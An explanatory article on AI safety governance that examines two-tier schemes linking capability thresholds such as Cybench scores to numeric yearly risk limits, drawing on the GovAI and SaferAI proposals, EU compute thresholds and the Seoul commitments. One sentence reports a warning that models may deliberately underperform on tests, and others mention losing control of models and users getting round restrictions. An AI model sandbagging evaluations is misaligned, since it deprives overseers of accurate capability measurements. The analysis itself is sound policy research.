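# Linking AI capability thresholds to numeric risk thresholds

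## What is a two-tier threshold scheme?

A two-tier threshold scheme is a method for deciding when an advanced AI model needs extra safety measures. A developer or regulator sets a numeric limit on acceptable risk and uses it to choose the level of model capability at which those measures become mandatory. Researchers proposed several versions in 2024 and 2025, citing aviation and nuclear power as precedents, where regulators have used numeric limits for decades.

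*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) gives a hypothetical example from cybersecurity. The top tier is a risk limit, set at a 1% chance per year that a model leads to more than $500 million in economic damage. (The paper prints "below $500M", evidently a slip.) A developer can't measure that chance directly, but it can count how many exercises the model solves in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises from security competitions. In the example, a model that solves 60% would push the yearly risk above 1% unless the developer protects the model from theft to a standard called security level 3. The working rule therefore refers only to the Cybench score and the security level. A developer whose model reaches 60% must have security level 3 in place or pause development until it does.

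In this field, risk means the probability of a harm over a stated period together with its severity. A *risk threshold*, which some writers call a risk tolerance, is a limit on that risk. The period matters as much as the percentage, because a limit of 1% a year allows roughly a 10% chance over a decade if each year is independent of the last. Where severity is hard to express in dollars or deaths, Campos and colleagues would accept a limit on the probability of a described event, such as a 10% yearly cap on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If the years are again independent, that cap allows a 65% chance of at least one such event over ten years.

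A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability at which extra safety measures become necessary, here 60% on Cybench. A *safeguard* is any one of those measures, such as protection against theft, filters on what users can ask, or checks on who the customers are. Campos and colleagues also use more general terms from risk management. They call the test score a *key risk indicator* (a measurable stand-in for risk) and the security level a *key control indicator* (a measurable stand-in for how well the safeguards work). A *risk model* connects the tiers by describing, step by step, how the capability leads to the harm, with a probability or quantity at each step.

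Only the capability threshold triggers duties directly. Once a developer's model scores 60%, the developer must maintain security level 3, regardless of current estimates of the probability of a $500 million attack. The 1% risk threshold guides the initial choice of 60% rather than 40% or 80%, and any later review of that choice.

### Compute thresholds

The best-known thresholds in AI law are based on *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, so they belong to neither tier. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training passes 10^25 operations. That figure still stood in July 2026, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in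 a week. At that rate, about a thousand such chips would have to run at full speed for a year to reach the EU threshold. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Heim and Koessler defend training compute thresholds, but only as an "initial filter". Training compute is easy to calculate, and outsiders can verify it. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, when no one can yet test the model. But it is a poor guide to how dangerous the finished model is. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, which tends to bring greater capabilities, which tend to bring more risk. Each of these relationships is loose, so the overall relationship between compute and risk is looser still. Heim and Koessler therefore want crossing the compute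 threshold to trigger notification, evaluation and risk assessment, and capability thresholds to determine which safeguards the model finally needs.

Heim and Koessler read the AI Act as mostly following this pattern. Providers whose models exceed the compute threshold must notify the European Commission and evaluate those models, and they may argue that a particular model poses no systemic risk. The Act fits the pattern imperfectly because it also requires these providers to mitigate systemic risks and secure their models, which looks like a safeguard duty that depends on compute. Heim and Koessler answer that the codes of practice under the Act can, and should, vary the safeguards with the results of evaluations.

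Compute thresholds have become a cruder filter since Heim and Koessler wrote in July 2024. Developers now gain much of a model's ability after training, by letting it reason for longer or sample many answers to the same question, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the thresholds don't account for this. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in one design might take only 10^24 in another that uses more compute when it is run. He would keep the thresholds only as a pre-screen. More models are also crossing the EU threshold. Heim and Koessler knew of one model on the EU market that had officially crossed it, plus a few that probably had. By April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to cross it within months, and the Commission had not committed to an update.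 Experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) disagreed about what role compute thresholds should have, but widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable.

### Why capability thresholds came first

The leading developers adopted capability thresholds before researchers had worked out how to tie them to numeric risk thresholds. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) describes all three as treating capability as a proxy for risk. Once a model passes a given capability level, the company presumes that the risk is unacceptable unless it adds safeguards.

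The reason for using capability thresholds was mostly practical. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the leading developers' industry body, presents them as a compromise. Capabilities are more closely tied to harm than compute is, and developers can measure them more easily than they can estimate risk, for which there is little historical data and no agreed account of how harm would occur. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a workshop during the February 2025 Paris AI Action Summit where experts said that thresholds are useful when someone can assess a model against them, and that governments can run capability tests too.

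How testable a threshold is depends a good deal on its wording. Pistillo collects complaints that the early policies were too vague to trigger anything reliably. One of OpenAI's levels depended on whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" with chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological weapons, and two careful evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model met that description. A Cybench score is much more precise, but it measures the harm people care about less directly.

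Even a perfect measurement of a capability leaves out much of what determines whether harm follows. Heim and Koessler point to other factors, such as how many malicious actors there are, how competent and willing they are, and how well society can cope with attacks. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that capability thresholds alone may miss how people use a system after its release.

As an invented example, suppose that with a certain model's help, each serious criminal attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $500 million in damage. If criminals make 50 attempts a year, the yearly chance of such an event is about 0.5%, which is within the 1% limit of the opening example. If they make 500 attempts, it is nearly 5%. Better defences at banks and hospitals would lower the chance that any one attempt causes this much damage, and could bring the risk back under the limit. The model's Cybench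 score would be the same in all three cases.

If the number of attackers grows tenfold, a developer that derived its capability threshold from a risk limit must either lower the score at which security level 3 becomes compulsory or require stronger safeguards at the same score. A developer with only a capability threshold has no rule that makes it respond to such changes. This is the main advantage of adding an upper tier. The drawback is that somebody has to estimate the number of attackers and the odds that each attempt succeeds. Several participants at the Paris workshop said it was difficult to translate between risk and capability thresholds, and Campos and colleagues acknowledge in discussing their own example that current methods make such quantitative links hard to establish.

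The Frontier Model Forum also describes a hybrid, the *outcome-based threshold*, citing Meta's policy of February 2025. The developer names an outcome it regards as intolerable, along with scenarios in which someone misuses a model to cause it. The developer then tests whether its model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios. The scenarios restore some of the missing context because they include an attacker and a target, but this approach does not by itself require anyone to state a probability.

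### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In the copy archived by AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory promises to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" without adequate mitigation, explain how it decided on them, and publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Each also promises not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation can keep its risks below the thresholds.

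The text doesn't specify what a threshold must consist of. A closing note allows companies to build thresholds from "model capabilities, estimates of risk, implemented safeguards, deployment contexts" or other relevant factors, and adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them. The main paragraphs refer to keeping *risks* below thresholds, which sounds like the upper tier of a two-tier scheme, but a company can comply using capability levels alone, without stating a probability. The closest the text comes to requiring an upper tier is the promise to explain how the thresholds were set. As worded, a company could keep that promise with either a numeric limit and the calculation behind it or a paragraph about expert judgement.

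Governments were no more specific. At the close of the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared "risk thresholds", including agreeing when model capabilities could pose severe risks without mitigation, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Because "risk threshold" here also covers a judgement about capabilities, the phrase is weak evidence that ministers had numeric limits in mind.

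### When a risk number is decorative

A company could publish a risk threshold beside capability thresholds that it picked for other reasons. A risk threshold constrains the capability thresholds if changing the number would change them, and it is *decorative* if the company could change or delete the number without affecting the capability thresholds or the decisions that rest on them.

If the limit in the opening example were cut from 1% a year to 0.1%, the developer should respond, perhaps by requiring security level 3 at a lower Cybench score or by requiring stronger security at 60%. If the developer would change neither the score nor the security level, the 1% limit played no part in choosing them.

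The change must be large for the test to be fair. Security levels come in coarse steps and estimates of yearly risk are rough, so a cut from 1% to 0.9% could leave everything unchanged even in a scheme designed in good faith. A tenfold cut is less likely to do so.

A harder problem is that outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer chose its risk limit or its capability threshold first. A developer might set the capability threshold at a score of 60% because its evaluators start to worry at about that point, estimate the resulting risk at 1% a year, and then announce 1% as its limit. The published policy would look the same as one in which the limit came first. If the developer releases its risk model, outsiders can tell the difference by entering another limit and seeing what score results. Otherwise, they can check whether later revisions change the capability thresholds when the risk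 limit or the risk estimates change.

Proposals for two-tier schemes differ in how tightly they tie capability thresholds to the risk threshold. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, would use the risk threshold only to inform the choice of capability thresholds, while Campos and colleagues want capability thresholds that keep risk below a fixed limit. In both cases, the test is whether changing the risk threshold would change the capability thresholds. If the risk threshold only informs the choice, the capability thresholds may shift by less than the arithmetic implies, because other considerations also matter. But if even a tenfold change in the risk threshold would not move them, it is not informing the choice.

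## What if the risk threshold only informs capability thresholds?

The best-known proposal of the looser kind came from GovAI in June 2024. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that AI companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. (The OECD's later workshop report has the same title.) When the OECD asked the public that summer which publications on thresholds were useful, respondents named the GovAI paper most often, according to the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, which Schuett led.

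Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as more principled, but give capability thresholds the larger role because companies can evaluate them more reliably.

Their example of a risk threshold limits how many percentage points cybercriminals' use of an AI system may add to their chance of causing a given amount of damage. It therefore applies to *marginal risk*, the increase in risk that a model causes over a stated baseline. Suppose the amount is $500 million, the permitted rise is one percentage point, and criminals would have a 3% chance per year of causing that much damage without the model. The model may then raise that chance to at most 4%.

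The choice of baseline can make such a limit ineffective. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that developers compare their models with various baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. If a company resets the baseline at every release, five releases could each add one point and raise the yearly chance from 3% to 8% without any of them breaching the limit. The limit only constrains the company over several years if the baseline stays fixed.

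### Direct and indirect use

A company uses a risk threshold *directly* when it estimates a particular model's risk and compares the estimate with the limit before making a decision, such as whether to release the model. It uses the threshold *indirectly* when it works out in advance the level of capability at which risk would exceed the limit.

If the company used the 1% yearly limit from the cybersecurity example directly, it would estimate the risk of each new model with its planned safeguards. It could release the model if the estimate were 0.6%, but at 2% it would add safeguards or wait. If it used the limit indirectly, it would first derive the 60% score, then run Cybench on each new model. It would not estimate the risk again until it reviewed the threshold.

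Koessler and colleagues want companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and also to compare them directly with risk estimates. For now the direct comparison is only an extra input, but they think it should arguably count for more if risk estimates improve. The direct comparison is also useful because it can account for how a model is released, which a capability threshold doesn't. Two models with the same Cybench score can pose quite different risks if one company sells access to vetted customers and another lets anyone download the model.

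Experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* were more supportive of using risk thresholds directly. On a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), their average agreement was 1.22 for using risk thresholds to inform deployment decisions and 0.56 for using them to set capability thresholds. The wording may explain part of the gap, because "inform" implies little commitment. Average agreement was 0.00 for a strict rule that a company may not deploy a system that exceeds a risk threshold.

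Opinion on indirect use also differed by employer. Respondents outside the private sector tended to agree that companies should base capability thresholds on risk thresholds (0.70), while private-sector respondents were neutral (-0.08). The sample was small, and not all private-sector respondents work for AI developers, but this is some evidence that the people closest to the companies were the least enthusiastic about the link that the GovAI proposal depends on.

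### Keeping a threshold that lets through too much risk

Koessler and colleagues say that a risk threshold should inform capability thresholds, not determine them. In their example, a company finds that one of its capability thresholds allows more risk than its risk threshold permits. The company may keep the capability threshold anyway, because the benefits are large or because it doubts the risk estimate.

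In the cybersecurity example, suppose a new study of criminal groups raises the estimated risk from a model scoring 55%, just below the 60% capability threshold, to 3% a year. A binding risk limit would force the company to lower the capability threshold or protect weaker models better. Under the GovAI proposal, the company may do either or leave the threshold unchanged.

Whether large benefits justify exceeding a risk limit depends on how the company chose that limit. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* compares the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries and finds that government agencies there commonly weigh a technology's benefits when they define acceptable risk. If the 1% limit already reflects the model's expected benefits, a company that cites those benefits to justify a 3% risk is counting them twice. If the benefits have turned out larger than expected,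 it would be cleaner to raise the limit openly.

Benefits are also hard to measure. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an Oxford meeting of experts, argues that companies should consider benefits alongside risks, but that nobody can compare the two well yet. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis suits safety-critical decisions poorly when uncertainty is high. So a company that overrides its risk estimate because of expected benefits may be relying on an even less reliable estimate.

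Doubt about the risk estimate is a more natural reason, but the true risk could be higher or lower than the estimate. If the plausible range around 3% runs from 0.3% to 30%, the company may be well within its limit, or it may have exceeded it thirtyfold. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to add a safety margin for uncertainty in their assessments and for safeguards that might fail. With such a margin, doubt is a reason to lower the capability threshold, whereas the GovAI proposal allows a company that doubts its estimate to leave the threshold where it is. The company also chose 60% using the same kind of estimate, so it should be able to explain why it trusted the method then and distrusts it now.

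Koessler and colleagues partly answer the worry that a risk threshold has no force if it only informs decisions. A company could be required to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further evaluations, when it keeps a capability threshold in these circumstances. Companies could also rely more on risk thresholds as risk estimates improve.

Notification forces someone senior to take responsibility for the decision and leaves a dated record that the risk estimate and the capability threshold no longer match, but it doesn't change the threshold. A board shares the company's commercial interests, and a regulator can do little without legal powers. Companies may not welcome the duty either. On a survey question about notifying an independent public body of an exceeded *capability* threshold, private-sector respondents averaged 0.5 and everyone else averaged 1.33.

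Further evaluations would help if the company is unsure what its model can do. In the example, though, the estimate rose because of new evidence about criminals. Running Cybench again would not show how many criminal groups there are, so the company would have to investigate the attackers instead. Most experts nonetheless seem to want further evaluation. The statement that companies should scrutinise a system further if it exceeds a risk threshold averaged 1.49, the third-highest of the survey's 98 statements.

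The promise to rely more on risk thresholds later doesn't specify how reliable the risk estimates must be, or who decides. A company could settle this by committing, for instance, to move a capability threshold whenever the whole plausible range of the estimate lies above the limit. A range of 2% to 5% would then force a change, while a range of 0.3% to 30% would lead to more research. Without some such commitment, a company can always cite uncertainty as a reason not to move the threshold. It could even cut its risk limit tenfold, change nothing else, and still claim to have taken the limit into account.

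### What the risk threshold adds

Koessler and colleagues give several arguments for having risk thresholds. Most are strongest when a company uses the threshold directly, so it is worth checking how far each still applies when the threshold only informs the capability tier.

One argument for risk thresholds is that they keep a company's attention on harm to society. That harm depends partly on the attackers, whom a capability score leaves out, and Ziosi and colleagues observe that this makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate. A risk threshold could also make discussion of *uplift*, the improvement that access to a model gives someone attempting a task, more precise. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that the phrase "meaningful uplift", as applied to biological weapons, identifies the right concern but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. A risk limit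 could supply them by defining uplift as meaningful once it takes the yearly risk past the limit. Indirect use keeps this advantage only if the company reruns its risk model from time to time. If it does the calculation once and then watches only the Cybench score, it is again leaving out the attackers.

Another argument is that risk thresholds allow a company to be equally strict about different dangers, though the GovAI paper concedes that risk estimates alone could achieve this. Suppose a company estimates that its cyber threshold leaves a 2% yearly chance of a harm of some given severity, and that its biological threshold leaves a 0.02% chance of an equally severe harm. The company can see the hundredfold gap without a risk threshold, and can close it by tightening the cyber threshold. But the estimates don't determine whether both risks should end up at 2%, at 0.02% or somewhere in between,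 so the risk threshold's own contribution is to set the overall level of strictness.

Equal strictness is also harder to define than it looks when harms differ in severity. A 1% yearly chance of $500 million in damage and a 0.001% yearly chance of $500 billion both have an expected loss of $5 million a year, so a company that limits expected loss would treat them alike. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) warns that this approach can class extreme but improbable harms as minimal risks, and describes an alternative in which a regulator looks at severity first and estimates probability only for the worst harms. The surveyed experts wanted different risk thresholds for different types of harm (1.22). Making those thresholds equally strict would require someone to decide how many dollars of damage are as bad as one death.

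If companies can disregard doubtful estimates, it is even harder to be equally strict across domains. The OECD reports that participants at the Paris workshop warned against applying one standard to every domain, because the evidence varies. Cybercrime is an established problem, while the risks of autonomous AI are more novel. Estimates will therefore be most doubtful for the newest risks, and a company that keeps its capability thresholds whenever it doubts an estimate would tend to be most lenient about those risks.

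Koessler and colleagues also argue that risk thresholds make a company more likely to act on its risk estimates. Without a threshold, managers can read an estimate of 3%, decide that 3% is tolerable, and carry on. Caputo and colleagues make a similar point about risk tiers, which require managers to define serious levels of risk in advance and commit to a response. The GovAI proposal gives up part of this benefit, because managers who can no longer call 3% tolerable can still call the estimate unreliable. They do have to give a reason, which they would not have to do without a threshold. The threshold also gives them a motive to produce low estimates.

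The last argument is that the field may not yet know enough to choose the safeguards that usually come with a capability threshold, such as security level 3. The surveyed experts agreed that it is still unclear which measures would be adequate for which capabilities (1.13). A risk threshold avoids fixing that choice too early, because the company can use whichever measures keep the risk below the limit, such as better security, checks on customers or monitoring.

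But this is largely an advantage of using the risk threshold directly. Under the GovAI proposal, the company still works from capability thresholds, so its rules still name specific safeguards. The risk threshold helps mainly when someone proposes a substitute safeguard. The company can then ask whether the substitute keeps estimated risk under 1%, rather than how closely it resembles security level 3.

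### Can one limit cover a general-purpose system?

A reactor can fail in many ways, but it has one main purpose and stays in one place. People use the same language model to write code, plan holidays and study chemistry, so its developer can't list everything that might go wrong. At the Paris workshop, some participants cited this generality, along with AI's novelty and the lack of data on past incidents, as a reason why AI can't easily have limits like aviation's. Others objected that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it, which is a fair answer about novelty but doesn't address generality.

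A better reply is to narrow the task. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) cites the GovAI paper's advice to start with a limited number of defined risk scenarios, because a complete risk model would be extremely difficult to build. A company can set a limit for large cyberattacks without estimating every other harm its model might do. Developers are similarly selective with capability thresholds, which they set mostly for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, so generality is no reason to prefer capability thresholds on their own.

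Narrowing the task leaves the total risk without a limit. If a model poses ten independent dangers, each with a yearly probability of 0.8% and a limit of 1%, it meets every limit, but the chance that at least one harm occurs is about 7.7% a year. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers seldom specify in their frameworks how to combine separate risks, or leave it implicit. They add that it is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable.

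Some harms may not fit a numeric limit. Caputo and colleagues doubt that anyone can usefully quantify damage to fundamental rights or to the information environment. They would define tiers with numbers where possible, with scenarios if numbers don't work, and with capabilities if scenarios don't work either. They consider cybersecurity the best candidate for numbers because it has established methods and systems for reporting incidents, and because minor AI-assisted attacks will probably come before major ones, so analysts can learn from them. On this view, a company could reasonably use a two-tier scheme for cyberattacks and omit the upper tier for other harms.

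### Who is to say what is acceptable?

Even with a perfect estimate, a company would still have to decide whether a 1% yearly chance of a $500 million attack is acceptable. People disagree about that, and those who bear the risk often don't profit from the model. The Frontier Model Forum expects setting risk thresholds to involve difficult discussions about such trade-offs among many parties. Some traditions reject the trade-off altogether. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* cites the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which rest on the view that some risks should be prohibited rather than managed.

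But a company that declines to state a number must still judge how much risk is acceptable. If it requires strong security at a Cybench score of 60% but not at 40%, it accepts whatever risk comes from models that score in between. Its capability threshold reflects a decision about acceptable risk that it hasn't disclosed and may not have recognised. Caputo and colleagues see a merit in defining unacceptable risk because doing so "forces people to decide how much risk they will accept". Prohibitions require a similar decision, since a developer subject to a rule that no model may help anyone build a biological weapon must still decide how sure it needs to be, based on imperfect tests, that its model can't.

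The reply is partly convincing, but a number can hide value judgements as well as expose them. Participants at the Paris workshop warned of this "quantification bias". A limit of 1% a year on the risk of attacks causing $500 million looks precise, but it doesn't cover ten thousand smaller frauds against pensioners, and it leaves open whether a hospital shutdown matters more than its cost in dollars. Outsiders could properly argue with a company's limit only if the company also published its reasons for choosing that harm and that unit.

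There is also no agreed method for choosing the level. The surveyed experts gave similar, fairly mild support to expert opinion (0.63), limits borrowed from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about inferring a limit from the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving (-0.02). *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists the lack of widely agreed criteria for intolerable risk as a persistent problem.

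Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, although they address their immediate recommendations to companies. In the meantime, a company could at least ask other people how much risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 0% for its process of defining acceptable risk, because the assessors found no evidence that the company had consulted the public or sought guidance from regulators on the question.

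## What if capability thresholds must keep risk below a fixed limit?

In February 2025, Campos and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, proposed a stricter two-tier scheme than GovAI's. They treat the risk threshold as a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed, so a capability threshold that would allow more risk has to change.

The developer first sets the risk threshold, then uses risk models to translate it into pairs of thresholds. Each pair consists of a key risk indicator (KRI) threshold and the key control indicator (KCI) threshold that safeguards must meet once the KRI threshold is reached. In the opening example, these are a 60% Cybench score and security level 3. The security level comes from a 2024 scale by the research organisation RAND that rates how hard it is for different attackers to steal a model. Analysts justify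 each pair by using the risk model to check that the risk remaining after safeguards is below the limit.

### How any two values fix the third

According to Campos and colleagues, once a developer has fixed two of the risk threshold, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold, the third follows. Their fictional example contains only one pair of KRI and KCI thresholds, so more invented numbers are needed to show how this works. Suppose the yearly chance of a $500 million attack doubles with every ten points a model gains on Cybench, and each step up in security cuts that chance by three-quarters.

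| Cybench score | Yearly risk at security level 2 | At security level 3 | At security level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.13% | 0.03% |
| 60% | 1% | 0.25% | 0.06% |
| 70% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.13% |
| 80% | 4% | 1% | 0.25% |

With a limit of 1% a year, security level 2 is enough until the model scores 60%, when the risk reaches the limit and the developer needs level 3. At 80% it needs level 4. A developer can also start from the security it already has and work out how capable its models can be. If it can manage only level 3, its models must score below 80%. Campos and colleagues think developers will often have to work this way, because few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so capability is the main thing a developer can vary.

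The table also shows how much risk a company accepts when it hasn't stated a limit. For example, a company whose model scores 80% and that has only level 2 security accepts a 4% risk each year. An earlier SaferAI post, *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, argues that many disputes about whether safeguards are adequate are really about how much risk is acceptable, which further testing of the model can't settle.

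On paper, then, the risk threshold in this scheme affects which level a model needs. If the limit in the table fell from 1% to 0.1%, a model scoring 60% would need level 4 instead of level 3, and none of the three levels would be enough for a model scoring 70%.

The relation is this simple only if one number captures all the safeguards. Security level 3 makes a model harder to steal, but a criminal can still misuse it as a paying customer. Campos and colleagues therefore want several kinds of KCI. Containment KCIs cover theft and the confinement of autonomous systems. Deployment KCIs cover misuse, and could measure how many times a month users get round the model's restrictions. For the most capable models, they add KCIs for "assurance processes", meaning methods that give positive evidence that a model able to cause great harm won't do so.

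A full version of the Cybench rule would need at least a deployment KCI beside the security level. Many combinations of the two could keep the risk under 1%, and a developer could not choose between them by arithmetic alone. Campos and colleagues suggest that a KCI can summarise the combined effect of several measures, so that a developer decides how much protection it needs before deciding how to provide it. To do that, the developer has to know how the measures work together.

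### When the safeguards are not ready

Campos and colleagues say a developer that can't meet the required KCI threshold must pause development until it can. Delaying the release would not be enough, because thieves can steal an unreleased model and, in some scenarios, developers lose control of a model during training.

They try to make such pauses rare by moving most of the work to the months before the main training run. The developer first sets its risk threshold and derives the pairs. It then uses scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it, to predict which KRI thresholds the model will cross. That leaves time for slow work, such as improving security, before a release date creates pressure to cut corners. During training, the developer mainly has to test the model repeatedly and look for dangers that the risk models don't include.

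Predicting a model's score matters more than pausing training. Suppose a model unexpectedly scores 65% while the company has only level 2 security. In the invented table, its risk is about 1.4% a year. Pausing training prevents that figure from rising, but someone could still steal the existing model, so the company stays over its limit until it improves its security.

Assurance processes are the hardest case. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated one that gave strong guarantees for large language models, and they ask developers to have credible plans for inventing them. But under a strict reading of the limit, once a model is so capable that only such a process could keep the risk below it, a plan is not enough and the developer would have to stop.

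In a later SaferAI paper, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove these harms can't happen. Aircraft makers have a comparable duty to show that a plane can still climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. Nobody can yet prove this kind of claim for today's AI models, whose behaviour comes from training and not from a design that engineers can check part by part. The table would have no acceptable entries for these harms.

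### Dividing the risk budget

Campos and colleagues compare the risk threshold to a budget that a developer divides among the capabilities it wants to build. A company that concentrates on coding could accept more risk from cyberattacks and less from other dangers, as long as the total stays within the limit.

If the 1% limit covers every kind of $500 million disaster and the company assigns half of it to cyberattacks, security level 3 in the table becomes necessary at a score of 50% instead of 60%. A shared budget caps the total risk, which separate limits do not. Campos and colleagues would let a capability's expected benefits influence its share of the budget, but a larger share for coding leaves less for everything else. Under the GovAI proposal, by contrast, a company can cite benefits as a reason to exceed the limit.

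A risk budget for one company does not limit the risk from the whole industry. Campos and colleagues define the risk threshold as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, but each developer has its own budget. If ten developers each used up a budget of 1% a year, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one such disaster would be nearly 10% a year. Someone would have to divide society's budget among the companies before any of them could divide its share among capabilities.

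The budget also works best when all the harms have a common unit, which they often lack. Campos and colleagues want developers eventually to state severity as a number, but for the short term they accept limits on the probability of described events, such as the 10% yearly cap for damage to critical infrastructure. A developer using such a limit does not have to assign a number to the severity of a blackout, but it must still estimate the probability. Two developers with the same 10% cap could derive very different capability thresholds unless the description specifies how much damage counts. For example, a hacker who stops a village's water pumps for an hour and one who cuts off a capital's electricity for a week have both damaged critical infrastructure.

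### Choosing what to measure

Besides test scores, Campos and colleagues want developers to watch *external* KRIs, such as cybercriminals' growing use of language models, or new software tools that make existing models more useful to attackers. If attacks become twice as frequent, every figure in the table roughly doubles, and a model scoring 50% needs security level 3.

After release, a developer could also count actual incidents in its records of how customers use the model. Campos and colleagues suggest setting thresholds on these counts in case the earlier risk modelling was too optimistic. This check is useful because it doesn't depend on the original estimate, but it works only for harms that start small, such as fraud, where a developer can learn from a rise in minor cases. It might come too late for biological attacks, because the first successful one might already be a catastrophe.

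Test scores can also stop being informative. Around the time Campos and colleagues published their example, leading models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 20% on Cybench. By the end of 2025, Claude 4.5 had reached 60%, the figure in the example. By July 2026, the best score was about 93%. That month, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) rejected Cybench as an indicator in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* because models were close to the maximum score. A company that had adopted the fictional rule would have needed security level 3 within a year and a different test soon afterwards. Touzet and colleagues warn that risk modelling may become less useful for this reason, and also if models learn to underperform deliberately on tests.

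Cybench scores were also hard to interpret from the start. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that no existing cybersecurity benchmark linked particular scores to concrete threats, such as an autonomous ransomware attack. Campos and colleagues propose designing tests by starting from the threat. Experts would first pick a harmful result, such as a ten-percentage-point rise in the chance that a criminal group gets malware into an S&P 500 company, and then work out which tasks a model would have to complete to produce it. A score on those tasks would have a meaning that outsiders could debate.

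### Is a strict rule on weak estimates an improvement?

In the earlier example, a new study raised a company's risk estimate to 3% a year. If the 1% limit is binding, the company can leave its rules unchanged only by showing that the new estimate is wrong. Managers who want to keep the rules will therefore push for a lower estimate, and the company makes the estimate itself.

Campos and colleagues try to guard against this by separating the executives who make risk decisions from those who advise on them, and by adding auditors and outside reviewers of the test methods. Touzet and colleagues sketch a system in which independent experts audit the developers' risk models and a regulator compares the results with a preset limit before a model's release.

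Even honest auditors would have little evidence to work with. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that the links between capabilities and risk are hard to establish, and that researchers lack a detailed understanding of how AI would cause serious harm in the real world. More than a year later, Ziosi and colleagues still listed tying acceptable risk to actual harms as an open problem in the field.

SaferAI has since tried to produce the missing estimates. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models that connect scores on Cybench and a similar test to the damage from cyberattacks. The researchers, including Campos and his co-author Papadatos, advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, human experts estimated increases in risk that were sometimes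 ten or more times those estimated by language models acting as experts. A tenfold error in the invented table would move the score at which level 3 becomes necessary by 33 points. The nine models also assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's abilities, so they contain no estimate of how much any safeguard reduces the risk, which is half of what a KRI and KCI pair requires.

Anterola and colleagues try to estimate how strong safeguards would need to be. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to expected cyber damage. To bring that down to $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what the public would have. Halving the limit to $500 million halves the permitted access to 0.74%, as the three-way relation implies. But the result also depends on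 their starting figure for global cybercrime damage, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Under the $1 billion limit, the permitted access would be about 7.4% at the low end of that range and 0.74% at the high end. They have no measurements showing what any real safeguard achieves.

Given such inputs, they don't base their capability threshold on the harm calculation. A model crosses their lowest threshold once it can complete, at least occasionally, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. They write that this threshold "would stand even if the expected-harm figures were revised". A threshold based on whether a model ever succeeds is easier to defend than a score derived from a disputed estimate. But it doesn't establish whether the risk from a model just below it is acceptable,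 which is the purpose of a risk threshold.

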